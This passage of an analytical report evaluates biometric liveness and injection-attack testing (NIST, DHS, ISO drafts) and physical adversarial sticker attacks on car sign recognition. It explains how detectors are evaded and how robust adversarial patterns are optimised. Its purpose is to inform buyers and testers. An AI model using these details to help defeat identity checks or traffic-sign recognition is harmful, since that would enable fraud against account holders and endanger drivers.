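All nine attack types appear in public documents, so developers could have built defences against any of them. NIST still planned to keep its selection secret to discourage tuning, noting that real attackers do not advertise their methods. After seeing the results, it named only the types that several developers could already detect well: photographs on paper or a screen, flexible silicone masks, and ordinary protective face masks, which count as an attack only in the evasion test.

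The names that would be most useful to a buyer are therefore missing. A bank can't tell whether type 4 is cheap or expensive to carry out, so it can't decide how much a 13% miss rate matters. It also can't check whether a FIDO laboratory has tried the same attack on the product it plans to buy. Secrecy is still reasonable, because a published list of badly detected attacks would help fraudsters at least as much as buyers. But it may become less effective if a tester reuses its images. NIST sent developers a report card after each algorithm finished, and a developer who can enter again can keep whatever changes improved the score.

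### Zooming in, video and combined scores

In most of the photograph attacks, the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands are visible. NIST also scored a version zoomed in to hide them. Four algorithms had missed none of the original attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. On the zoomed version, idrnd-001 missed 0.5%, idrnd-000 missed 1.1% and idemia-011 missed 2.8%, while alice-001 fell out of the top ten, so it missed roughly 6% or more. In the evasion test, aware-002's miss rate rose from 8% to 31%. Ngan and colleagues write that errors increased for all algorithms, but facedirect-002's miss rate in the evasion test fell from 47% to 30%.

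The likely explanation is that many algorithms had partly learned to detect hands and edges, which are easy clues in a stored collection. These clues are much weaker in practice because a fraudster at home decides what is in the frame, so the zoomed figures are probably the better guide to remote identity checks.

Video helped some algorithms and hurt others. NIST had 747 videos, each with a matching still from the same session, but only 79 showed impersonation attacks. At a 1% false alarm rate, kasikornlabs-000's miss rate fell from 10% on stills to 4% on video, while kakao-001's rose from 1% to 4%, or from one missed attack to three. The results at the other operating point, which limits misses to 1%, depend even more on single items. One miss in 79 attacks exceeds that limit, so the attack that is hardest to detect in effect sets the threshold. At this operating point, hyperverge-002's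 false alarm rate was 100% on stills and 7% on video, a difference that could come from one hard-to-detect photograph.

Ngan and colleagues reduced misses on some attacks by adding up the scores of four strong algorithms for each image. For impersonation, misses at 1% false alarms fell from 7% for the best single algorithm to 0.4% on type 1, and from 13% to 10% on type 4. For evasion, a slightly different group of four cut misses on type 4 from 62% to 26%. Adding scores can also increase misses, because algorithms that cannot detect an attack dilute the score of one that can. On type 5, the evasion group missed 4%, while the best single algorithm missed nothing. On the zoomed photographs, the group missed 15%, compared with 6% for the best single algorithm.

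These gains are probably a little overstated, because NIST picked the members of each group for doing well in the same test, and other algorithms might do better against new attacks. Running several algorithms also takes more time. The four impersonation algorithms together took about 11 seconds to process each picture on NIST's server, though a company could run them in parallel and wait less than four seconds.

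Ngan and colleagues also compared false alarms across six groups defined by race and sex, after setting each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 3% of white men. Some algorithms flagged other groups more often, but no group did worse with every algorithm, so a buyer has to check the results for the particular algorithm. The comparison covered only bona fide photographs, so it does not show whether masks of some faces are easier to detect than masks of others.

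### What a stored image leaves out

NIST's 2023 test used stored images, which cannot respond to a detector. It therefore excluded active detectors, which ask the user to blink or turn his head, or flash coloured light at the face and analyse the reflection. It also excluded near-infrared light and depth sensors, which should make a flat photograph much easier to catch. A product with good hardware may thus do far better than its software did in the test. NIST also excluded injection attacks.

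In NIST's stored-image test, the attacker cannot respond to a rejection. In a live session, someone whose photograph is rejected can tilt it, dim the screen or try another print. NIST gave every algorithm the same images, and nobody adjusted them after a failure. This makes the comparison fair, but it probably understates what a patient attacker could do to any one product.

NIST's stored-image test suits some uses very well. If a shop takes a passport photograph and sends it to the passport office, the office has only the picture to examine, much as NIST's algorithms did. The test suits a banking app less well, because the app controls the phone's camera and can ask the customer to move.

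### The DHS Demonstration

DHS ran its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration in three tracks, covering identity documents, face matching and liveness. HSToday's *DHS S&T Announces Track 3 of the Remote Identity Validation Tech Demo* says the aims included measuring performance against realistic and sophisticated attacks and informing standards and certification. The liveness track had six active and 15 passive systems. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, DHS recruited 660 people and carried out more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Paravision (2025), a participating supplier, describes the attacks as images, videos and masks.

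The passive half of Homeland Security's live test used stored images, as NIST's test did. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* that DHS scored the passive systems on new images, all well lit and taken under staff supervision. Several of them work at the laboratory that runs such studies for DHS, and one works for DHS itself.

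The median active system accepted honest users 85% of the time, and individual systems ranged from 41% to 94%. The median passive system made no errors on honest users, though the worst accepted only 62% of them. Active systems seem harder to use, but part of the gap may come from the test, because staff helped take the pictures for the passive systems. Active systems also wrongly rejected 20% of people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of those aged 18 to 45. NIST's comparison by race and sex could not have revealed this difference.

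Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of the attacks that used screens or printouts, which are among the oldest and simplest attacks on face recognition, but one system missed 88% of them. Biometric Update also reports that error rates varied significantly between phones, for both honest users and attackers.

Speed was another criterion. ID R&D's product page *IDLive® Face* claims that the company's passive system stopped every attack and took one second, compared with the five-second benchmark.

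### The 2025 Rally

In 2025, DHS followed the Demonstration with the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which tested six active and 12 passive systems in its liveness phase. DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of the 12 passive systems met at least the threshold for false alarms, but only one met the threshold for missed attacks. Among the active systems, three met at least the threshold for missed attacks and two met the threshold for false alarms.

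Three suppliers said that the better results were theirs. Paravision's passive system missed 1.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of honest users. Idemia's active system met every threshold, missing 3.3% of attacks and wrongly flagging 4.8% of honest users. Identy.io's active system was the only system in the Rally that missed no attacks, according to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). However, it wrongly flagged about 6% of honest users, just over the 5% threshold.

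Some published comparisons between active and passive systems are misleading. Paravision's passive system took 2.3 seconds on average and Idemia's active system took 23, but DHS measured only the software's running time for passive systems and the whole transaction for active ones, including the time people took to follow the instructions. The Identy.io announcement confirms that the passive systems again processed samples taken earlier, while real users completed the whole capture process with the active ones. Paravision (2026) claims that its system outperformed the best active system in both security and user experience. The security claim can be true only if "best" means Idemia's system, because Identy.io's stopped every attack.

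A system can also block every attack in one class and still fail overall. DHS sorted the attacks into classes A, B and C. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system blocked every class C attack. Since only Paravision's passive system met the threshold for missed attacks, Aware's must have let through too many from the other two classes. Aware's active system blocked every attack in classes A and B. A supplier could accurately advertise either result, so a buyer needs the figures for all three classes.

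DHS gave the systems code names, and suppliers decide whether to reveal theirs. Those with good results are naturally more likely to do so. The supplier of the active system that came last on every measure remains anonymous. The code names also change between events. PAD-P9 was ID R&D's system in the Demonstration and Paravision's in the Rally, so a buyer looking up a code has to check which test it belongs to.

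### Honest users in poor light

Howard and colleagues tested how often detectors raise false alarms on honest users when conditions get worse. In September 2024 they had 634 paid volunteers take selfies with three phones, an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. All the volunteers used an app that took the picture automatically, without staff help. About half also had staff guide them through one selfie in office lighting and one in near darkness. The researchers then ran nine commercial passive detectors on the pictures. They presented no attacks, so the study measures only false alarms. Their benchmark was a false alarm rate below 3% on every phone.

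| | Office light, staff-guided | Automatic capture | Low light, staff-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems below 3% on every phone | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Median false alarm rate | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Average false alarm rate | 4% | 8% | 14% |
| System C, worst phone | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| System F, worst phone | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| System G, worst phone | 0% | 0% | 2% |

System C performed perfectly in office light. In low light it wrongly flagged 66% of users on the iPhone but only 4% on the Samsung, so a low-light test on the Samsung alone would have missed most of the problem. Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of the conditions from differences between suppliers and phones. In the model, a typical system's false-alarm rate is 1.4% in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light.

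The low-light result is fairly easy to interpret because staff guided the capture in both cases. The automatic capture result is harder to interpret because the lighting was warmer and more frontal than in the staff-guided office sessions, and the app cropped faces differently on the iPhone than on the other two phones. Any of these differences could account for part of the increase.

False alarms among honest users can also weaken security. Nearly everyone who uses an identity check is honest, so the owner of a system with many false alarms will hear mostly from angry customers. Howard and colleagues warn that owners may respond by loosening the threshold, which lets more attacks through even in good light.

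The DHS study also shows a weakness in NIST's first operating point. NIST found the threshold that gives exactly 1% false alarms after it had the scores, but a working product needs its threshold in advance. The suppliers in the DHS study had aimed for 1% false alarms, yet System B flagged between 25% and 44% of honest users in office light, depending on the phone. NIST's miss rates therefore depend on a well-set threshold, and some suppliers evidently cannot set one for a camera and room they have not seen.

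### How far the newer results replace the 2023 figures

NIST does not seem to have published a second round of its liveness test, although its *FATE MORPH* page, which covers a related test of photographs blended from two people's faces, lists new results as recently as January 2026. The 2023 liveness figures describe prototypes that are now more than three years old, so they are not a reliable guide to the error rates of products on sale today.

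The DHS results are better evidence than NIST's of how good current products are, because they are newer, include active systems and come from ordinary phones. They also support NIST's main finding, since the gap between the best and worst products was still very wide in 2025. It is much less clear whether the market as a whole has improved. Two passive systems stopped every attack in the Demonstration and none did in the Rally, but the entrants were not all the same and the Rally's attacks may have been harder.

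The DHS results do not replace NIST's figures for individual attack types. Nobody outside NIST can tell whether the DHS attacks included anything like type 4, and the public DHS reports do not break down error rates by named algorithm and attack type as NIST does. Developers may have since learned to detect type 4 reliably, but there is no public evidence either way. A buyer can get closer to an answer by asking the supplier for its DHS code name, the software version DHS tested, and its error rates for each attack class and phone.

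## Testing for fake video fed in behind the camera

The FIDO, NIST and DHS tests presented masks, printouts and tablets to a camera. An injection attack feeds video in behind the camera, and neither ISO/IEC 30107-3 nor NIST's test covers it. A product can therefore hold a liveness certificate even if nobody has tested it against injected video.

A presentation attack detector looks for traces of an artefact, such as the edge of a photograph or the glare of a screen. If a fraudster plays a genuine recording of a bank customer's face on a tablet and points his phone at it, the phone films the tablet as well as the face, so there are traces for the detector to find. If he instead injects the recording behind the camera, the software receives the original footage of a living person. The detector may correctly conclude that the face was live when it was filmed, but the bank still opens an account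 for the fraudster.

Better detectors may push attackers towards injection. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* covers a talk by Kévin Carta, director of the French testing laboratory CLR Labs. He said the best detectors easily recognise an attack shown on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

An injection test cannot replace a presentation attack test either, because the laboratory holds nothing up to the camera. In *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, Haider warns buyers that passing one test does not show that a system can resist the other kind of attack. He adds that FIDO's face verification requirements address injection but do not require an independent laboratory to attempt it.

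### A provisional specification and an unfinished standard

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved CEN/TS 18099, a specification for testing injection attack detection, in October 2024 and published it that November. The approval is for provisional application and initially lasts three years, according to the opening pages reproduced in iTeh's shop listing, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. After two years, in late 2026, CEN asks its members whether to turn the specification into a full European Standard.

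The 2025 and 2026 versions that some sellers and laboratories cite seem to be national editions of the 2024 text, not revisions. The Slovenian edition of February 2025 is labelled identical to the CEN document. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the catalogue entry for the Swedish edition, lists the same scope and page count (37). Seeing "18099:2026" on a certificate therefore does not necessarily mean that the laboratory used a newer or harder test.

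ISO/IEC 25456, the international standard that builds on it, is still a working draft, according to the project's official page, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*. The timetable in ISO's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) had it well past that stage by January 2026 and published in July 2027. That date now looks optimistic. Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* reports that in February 2026 Chris Allgrove, chief technology officer of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories, expected to wait almost two more years for a mature standard.

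The most detailed text is ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft from April 2025. The levels, scores and pass rules below come from this draft and may change. They match those in the 2024 proposal. The European specification has almost the same chapters, so its figures are probably close.

### How the video gets in and what it shows

ISO's draft separates the injection method, which is how the data enters, from the injection attack instrument, which is what the data shows. In one group of methods, the attacker gives the software a fake camera that it treats as real. In the other, the real camera keeps working, but the attacker replaces its data on the way to the recognition software. The instrument may be an unaltered recording of the victim, a recording altered into a deepfake, or a wholly artificial face. An attack type is a combination of one method and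 one species of instrument.

Injection and deepfakes can each occur without the other, though people often confuse them. Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel* describes a panel in which one supplier pointed out that not all deepfakes arrive by injection, and another that an attacker can inject genuine footage of someone who never knew he was on film. A deepfake detector should pass that footage as genuine, and a virtual camera detector should pass a deepfake that a fraudster shows to a real camera.

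Defences against injection methods examine the device and the data path for signs of a virtual camera, an emulator (a program that imitates a phone on a computer), or a phone whose owner has removed its built-in restrictions. They can work no matter how convincing the video is. But an app cannot reliably verify that its data came from the real camera, so developers usually use cryptography to protect the data from alteration. ISO's draft does not cover how to evaluate their implementation of it, so a buyer needs other evidence that it was done well. Signing pictures inside the camera would help, but experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* do not expect this to become mandatory soon.

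Defences against instruments examine the pictures. The software can ask the user to turn his head, or change the camera's focus in a pattern that the video has to show. If the only challenges are "right then left" and "left then right", a prepared video fits half of all sessions. The draft describes more than a hundred possible orders as a large number. With that many, a prepared video would fit fewer than 1% of sessions, but a fraudster with unlimited attempts might still succeed nearly a hundred times in 10,000 sessions.

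A live deepfake can follow any challenge, but it usually has more flaws than a prepared video, such as an odd blur around the mouth, and the software can look for those. Random challenges and flaw detection therefore work best together, because the challenges force the attacker to use a live deepfake, which is easier to detect.

If the product blocks the laboratory's virtual camera, no fake video reaches the software that examines the pictures, so the laboratory cannot test that second kind of defence. Under the draft, a laboratory that cannot get any injection method to work in the time allowed need not make any instruments. The product can then pass on its method defences alone, and the buyer does not learn how it would handle a deepfake if somebody later found a new way in. A separate ISO project, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, covers the testing of deepfake detectors and may eventually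 fill this gap.

Methods also differ between platforms. According to the draft, a software virtual camera works on a computer but not on a smartphone, where the operating system gives priority to the built-in camera. Attackers can still inject video on phones but usually need more skill. Allgrove says most injection attacks target Android devices, but a certificate for the iPhone version of a product may not cover its Android or browser versions.

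### Three levels of testing

| April 2025 draft | Basic (level 1) | Substantial (level 2) | High (level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument species | none | at least 10 | at least 15 |
| Injection methods | none | at least 2 | at least 3 |
| Effort | supplier's self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory | 25 person-days | at least 30 person-days |

The Basic level requires only a statement that the product meets minimum technical requirements, and no attacks are tested. A supplier could claim conformity at this level without anyone outside the company examining the product.

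At the two higher levels, the laboratory works from a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should withstand and its defences. The supplier may write it, but the laboratory must check that it covers all existing threats. The laboratory must also use some species and methods that the security target does not list, which makes it harder for a supplier to prepare only for the attacks it named.

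The person-days have to cover the security target, the instruments, the testing and the report, which leaves at most 2.5 days per species at the Substantial level. At the High level the minimum is only 2 days per species, so a High test covers more species but doesn't necessarily test each one more thoroughly, unless the laboratory goes well beyond 30 days. The draft also does not require every species to be tested with every method. Ten species and two methods make 20 possible attack types, of which the laboratory has to try at least ten.

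### Why there is no error rate for attacks

The draft requires an ordinary error rate for honest users. The laboratory runs at least 300 genuine transactions and reports BPCER, or the false non-match rate for a full system. The result must agree with the figure in the security target. The draft recommends a maximum of 15%, which is lenient because FIDO's limit on false rejects is at most 7%. The draft also gives both rates the same formula, which counts only honest users whom the product flags as attackers. This looks like a drafting error, because a full system can also reject honest users whose faces fail to match.

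The draft has no counterpart to APCER for attacks and sets no percentage of them that may succeed. If an attack gets through once, the laboratory has discovered a vulnerability, and if it gets through again, the laboratory has exploited it. The product then fails if the attack's difficulty falls within the level of the evaluation. According to ISO's draft, it does not take many injections or people to establish whether a species of attack instrument succeeds reproducibly.

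The main argument for this rule is that injection is easy to repeat. An attacker in a silicone mask has to sit in front of a camera for every attempt, while a program can send an injected video repeatedly. If a product stopped 99% of injected videos, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would still open about 100 accounts. At a 7% success rate, FIDO's limit for masks, the attacker would open 700. Allgrove also says that injection may take more effort to start but, unlike presentation attacks, it scales.

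Published forecasts of how many attacks to expect are too inconsistent to rely on, though. Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow* puts the number at more than 300 million in 2028, growing by 57% a year. The outlet's article on the European discussions cites the same market report for a total of more than 4 billion by 2028. At that growth rate, 300 million attacks in 2028 would imply a total of fewer than 1 billion through that year.

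Two or three tries are enough for the rule to catch an attack that succeeds nearly every time, but the rule often misses one that succeeds only occasionally. If an attack works 5% of the time and the laboratory tries it 20 times, the laboratory has only about a one in four chance of seeing the two successes the rule requires. An attacker who used the same attack 10,000 times would open around 500 accounts.

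The draft sets no minimum number of attempts per attack type. It also doesn't require the test report to state how many attempts were made, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the success rate as they could for a FIDO test. Requiring the report to give the number of attempts and successes for each attack type would take laboratories very little work and would not change the pass rule.

### Scoring one attack

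Whether a successful attack counts depends on its attack potential, a score for the effort and resources it requires. The scoring comes from Common Criteria evaluations of smartcards, which assess how capable an attacker must be to break the card. Failed attempts matter little there, because an attacker needs to extract the secret key only once. The joint working group writing the standard draws on ISO's information security and biometrics committees, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. This shared membership helps explain why the standard uses error rates for honest users and points for attackers.

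The laboratory gives each attack two scores. The discovery score measures the effort of devising the attack and making it work for the first time. The exploitation score measures the effort of repeating it under real conditions with the knowledge and tools from discovery. The sum of the two scores puts the attack in one of five bands: no rating (0 to 9 points), basic (10 to 19), enhanced basic (20 to 29), moderate (30 to 39) and high (40 or more). The draft matches the upper four bands to Common Criteria's levels of vulnerability analysis.

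A hypothetical attack might have these scores:

| Factor | Discovery | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | under 25 days: 6 | under one day: 3 |
| Expertise | expert: 5 | proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | restricted information: 2 | public information: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 2 | specialised: 4 |
| Subtotal | 15 | 9 |

The attack has 24 points so far. The same equipment scores more in exploitation, presumably because every repetition needs it again.

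Three factors remain. Access to the product adds 0, 2 or 4 points in each phase. In discovery, access counts as easy if anyone can buy the product at a reasonable price, and difficult if only identified users can get it or if the laboratory had to switch off an important defence to make progress. Access to the victim's biometric data adds nothing if a photograph from social media is enough, 4 points per phase if the attacker probably needs direct contact with the victim, and 8 if he needs the victim's full cooperation. An operator who watches remotely adds 2 points in discovery and 3 in exploitation.

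| Conditions | Points added | Total | Band | Substantial test | High test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product easy to obtain, photograph online, nobody watching | 0 | 24 | enhanced basic | fail | fail |
| Access to the product difficult in both phases | 8 | 32 | moderate | fail | fail |
| As above, with a remote operator in both phases | 13 | 37 | moderate | fail | fail |
| Access to the product difficult and contact with the victim needed, in both phases | 16 | 40 | high | pass | fail |

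Access to the product adds at most 8 points, which is not enough by itself to bring the attack to 40. An attack that reaches 40 points no longer counts in a Substantial test, though it still counts in a High test. The product then passes the Substantial test if no other attack succeeded, and the draft treats the successful attack as a residual risk.

### What a pass depends on

The most worrying attacks are hard to discover but trivial to repeat. The draft adds the scores for these two phases, but its weights mostly prevent a difficult discovery from excluding such an attack from testing. Suppose discovery took months of work by several kinds of expert, the supplier's most closely guarded information, several pieces of custom-built equipment and difficult access to the product. Suppose also that anyone can then repeat the attack within an hour, with nobody watching, using ordinary equipment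 and a photograph from social media. The total is 33 points, the maximum for an attack this easy to repeat, so such an attack always counts in a Substantial test.

Attacks that take a little more effort to repeat can escape. If the repetition in this example required most of a day, a proficient attacker and specialised equipment, it would add 9 points and bring the total to 42. A criminal group could easily do that for each valuable account.

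Scores near 40 also depend heavily on the laboratory's judgement. In the last row of the table, a laboratory that thought discovery required only a proficient attacker instead of an expert would take off 3 points, leaving 37, and the product would fail its Substantial test. Two competent laboratories could plausibly disagree about this. They could also disagree about whether an attack is "not practical", a mark for attacks that only an organisation such as an intelligence agency could carry out. A "not practical" mark on any one factor excludes the attack from the count.

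Laboratories may not yet agree on the upper limit either. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post, an iBeta manager says he believes a level 3 test covers attacks of up to 49 points. ISO's draft has no upper limit for the high band. The hypothetical attack would reach 53 points if access to the product were difficult, the attacker needed the victim's full cooperation in both phases, and an operator watched remotely. It would fail a product at the High level under the draft, but iBeta might not count it.

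A pass depends even more on how hard the testers tried, because they can only score the attacks they find. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* describes a test outside the European specification, in which the security firm Citadelo spent 16 days trying to inject video into a product from the supplier Innovatrics and failed. Citadelo had no access to the source code or internal documents. The result is reasonable evidence that the product can resist an outsider with a few weeks, but much weaker evidence that it can resist an attacker with several months or a contact inside the company. Working groups are discussing a minimum international list of injection methods, which would at least ensure that every laboratory tries the same basic ones.

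Suppliers still quote error rates. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection* reports an APCER of zero and a BPCER of 1.3% for the company's iPhone software. If CLR Labs ran the draft's minimum of 300 genuine transactions, a BPCER of 1.3% would mean four rejections. The APCER of zero adds almost nothing to the certificate, because under the draft's rule the product would have failed at the High level if any practical attack had worked twice. The APCER would be more informative if the number of attempts were also reported.

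Demand for these certificates is growing quickly, partly for legal reasons. Veridas, another supplier that CLR Labs has certified at the High level, says that a European technical standard on remote identity proofing makes the test mandatory and that banks must comply with new anti-money-laundering rules from 10 July 2027. Veridas has an interest in saying so, but iBeta also says that many suppliers are seeking tests because of a mandatory European date.

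The certificates will probably go out of date faster than those for masks. ISO's draft notes that an attack's level can change over time, and iBeta expects scores to fall as better tools reduce the expertise an attack requires. The 40-point attack in the table would drop to 37 if someone published a tool that let a proficient attacker do the expert's work. A product that passed at the Substantial level despite being open to that attack would then fail if retested, even though the product had not changed. Allgrove therefore recommends repeating the tests regularly. A buyer can also ask for the full report, which the supplier may keep private, and check whether it lists any successful attacks that scored just above the limit.

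## Altered traffic signs tested on commercial cars

Feeding false video into a car is hard, but altering a road sign takes only a sticker and a minute alone with the sign. Researchers have used altered signs to fool academic models since 2017, often with high success rates, but few teams have tested them on commercial cars. In those tests, one set of attacks failed almost completely, while a later set almost always worked.

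### The first sticker experiments

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would label it a speed limit sign. They built two classifiers and had full access to both when designing the stickers. LISA-CNN covered 17 common American signs and labelled 91% of ordinary test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN was trained on a German collection of sign images in which the team had replaced the stop signs with American ones, and its accuracy was 95.7%.

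In the first of the experiment's two stages, the team photographed the sign from 15 fixed positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60 degrees. They tested the 60-degree angle only from 5 feet away, and every view from beyond 20 feet was head-on. A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted and had also classified the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. Without the second condition, the team could have attributed errors to the stickers that were actually caused by distance.

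In the second stage, they mounted a phone on a car, started filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). The team then classified every tenth frame.

| Altered stop sign | Classifier | Success in fixed photographs | Success in drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster of a subtly altered sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 67% | none given |
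| Black and white art stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed in five of the 15 positions, all within 10 feet of the sign. In four of the five, the classifier correctly identified the stop sign. A car that first identified the sign correctly from 10 feet away could not stop in time at ordinary speeds, so an attack that succeeds in two thirds of photographs could be as dangerous as one that succeeds in all of them.

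A person cropped each photograph around the sign before it went to the classifier. When Eykholt and colleagues used a looser random crop, the art stickers produced the intended label in only 70% of images with LISA-CNN and 60% with GTSRB-CNN, though the classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100%, respectively. In a car, a detector must first find the sign in the whole scene, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected on these grounds, using data that the sticker team had shared. The sticker team later fooled a detector too, but had to adapt its method to do so.

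### Averaging over many views

A pattern tuned to a single photograph usually stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by tuning the pattern to many simulated views at once, a method they called expectation over transformation. It searches for

x* = argmax over x′ of E over t∼T [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

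Here x is the original pattern, x′ is a candidate alteration, and x* is the best one found. Each t is a transformation, such as turning the object, dimming the light or shifting a printed colour, so t(x′) is the altered pattern as the camera would record it. T is the probability distribution over the transformations the attacker expects, and E is the average over T. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to y, the label the attacker wants. The function d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for that difference. The attacker's loss is −log P, and the first term serves to minimize its average.

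Suppose one pattern gets the wanted label with 99% probability from straight ahead but only 1% from an angle, while another gets 60% from both. An attacker who considered only the head-on view would pick the first. An attacker using expectation over transformation would pick the second, because its average log probability is about −0.5, compared with −2.3 for the first. The logarithm heavily penalises near-total failure from any view.

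Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a general image classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, a turtle in two and something else in 16. The method worked less well on a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, which received the intended label in 59 photographs and the correct one in 10. Results with real objects depend on how well T matches real-world conditions, which the attacker can only approximate. Covering a wider range of views also generally requires a more visible change.

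Eykholt and colleagues averaged over views in the same way, but they used real photographs of the sign as well as artificial transformations. They also confined the change to chosen areas of the sign and penalised colours that a printer reproduces badly. A published pattern depends on assumptions about distance, light and printing. If a tester uses a pattern designed for close, head-on views and it fails on a bend at dusk, the failure may have little to do with the car.

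### Three published attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks by driving four production cars past altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The attacks were the sticker method described above, the method of Zhao and colleagues, and the one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. The team designed the patterns on two common object detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, as stand-ins for the cars' own models, and relied on the patterns also working on the cars. All tests took place outdoors on sunny afternoons, and the team used a light meter to keep brightness between 25,000 and 30,000 lux.

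The team tried 30 combinations of attack, car and sign, with three runs of each. In 28 combinations the attack failed.

| Car | Result |
|---|---|
| C1 | every attack failed |
| C2 | two attacks on stop sign recognition succeeded, with 100% reliability; the rest failed |
| C3 | every attack failed |
| C4 | every attack failed |

Two successes in 30 give an overall rate of about 7%, far below the rates in earlier papers on academic models. This average doesn't describe any of the four cars well, because three resisted everything, while C2's stop sign recognition failed every time against the right pattern. The average can mislead C2's owners because the other cars' resistance doesn't protect them, just as a face detector's average across mask types can mislead a bank.

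Wang and colleagues say that attacks from the academic literature can work reliably on a commercial system but do not currently generalise across cars and sign types. They estimate that their tests cover at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, which leaves up to two thirds of that market untested. Their conclusion applies only to transfer attacks. The team lists five car models, one of them a decoy, so that nobody can match a result to a model. This protects owners of the vulnerable car, but it also means buyers cannot use the results to choose a car.

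Three runs can identify an attack that nearly always works, but they are too few to assess one that works only sometimes. If an attack fails in three independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is 63%. An attack that hid a stop sign on a third of drives would be a serious danger, but it would fail all three runs about 30% of the time.

The public heard mainly about the successful attacks. UC Irvine (2025), where much of the team worked, announced the study under a headline about "consumer driverless vehicle safety deficiencies" and stressed that sticker attacks are cheap and easy. Both points are fair for C2, but few readers would guess from the headline that 28 of the 30 combinations had failed.

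### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues suspect that one major reason for the low success rate is that many commercial systems remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, rather than for just a few seconds. They call this design spatial memorisation, and had to infer it from how the cars behaved.

With such a memory, one correct detection can defeat a hiding attack, and one false detection can complete an appearing attack. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced two system-level metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, that take the memory into account. If the attack works in each of *m* frames with the same probability *p*, and the frames are independent, the logic reduces to:

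chance that hiding succeeds = *p*^*m*

chance that appearing succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

A camera that films a sign for two seconds at 30 frames per second captures 60 frames. An attack that hides the sign in 95% of frames hides it in all 60 only 4.6% of the time. An attack that makes a false sign appear in 5% of frames succeeds at least once 95.4% of the time. To hide the sign on 95% of drives, an attack would have to work in about 99.9% of frames.

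This is why Wang and colleagues warn that model-level success rates can misstate system-level success by about 50 percentage points. With five frames and a 50% success rate in each, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and appearing 96.9%, so the frame-level rate is 46.9 points too high for hiding and 46.9 points too low for appearing. These figures come from the formulas, not from measurements on the cars. The error can also be larger. In the 60-frame example, the frame-level rate overstates hiding by about 90 points.

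Eykholt and colleagues had earlier expected a different system, in which a car would classify a sample of frames and take a majority vote, so an attack could succeed by fooling a high proportion of frames. The art stickers fooled LISA-CNN in 84.8% of drive-by frames. A pattern with that success rate would fool a majority vote over five independent frames 97% of the time. If one correct reading were enough for the car to remember the stop sign, the same pattern would hide the sign over those five frames only 44% of the time.

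The calculation also assumes that the car registers a sign after a single frame. A manufacturer might instead require several frames in a row, so that the car doesn't brake when it briefly mistakes a red poster for a sign. If the car needed three consecutive detections, the attack that hides the sign in 95% of frames would succeed on about 99% of drives instead of 4.6%, and the appearing attack that works in 5% of frames would succeed on fewer than 1%. An outsider therefore needs to know what the car requires before it stores a sign, as well as whether it stores signs at all.

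### Frames that fail together

Real frames are not independent. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same picture, so an attack that works in one will usually work in the next. Conditions such as low sun can also help or spoil an attack for a whole drive. The table shows how much this dependence matters over 60 frames when one detection is enough, with the hiding attack working in 95% of all frames and the appearing attack in 5%.

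| How the frames are related | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 are independent | 4.6% | 95.4% |
| They form six independent blocks of ten identical frames | 73.5% | 26.5% |
| All 60 are identical within a drive | 95% | 5% |
| On every drive, the same three frames differ from the rest | 0% | 100% |

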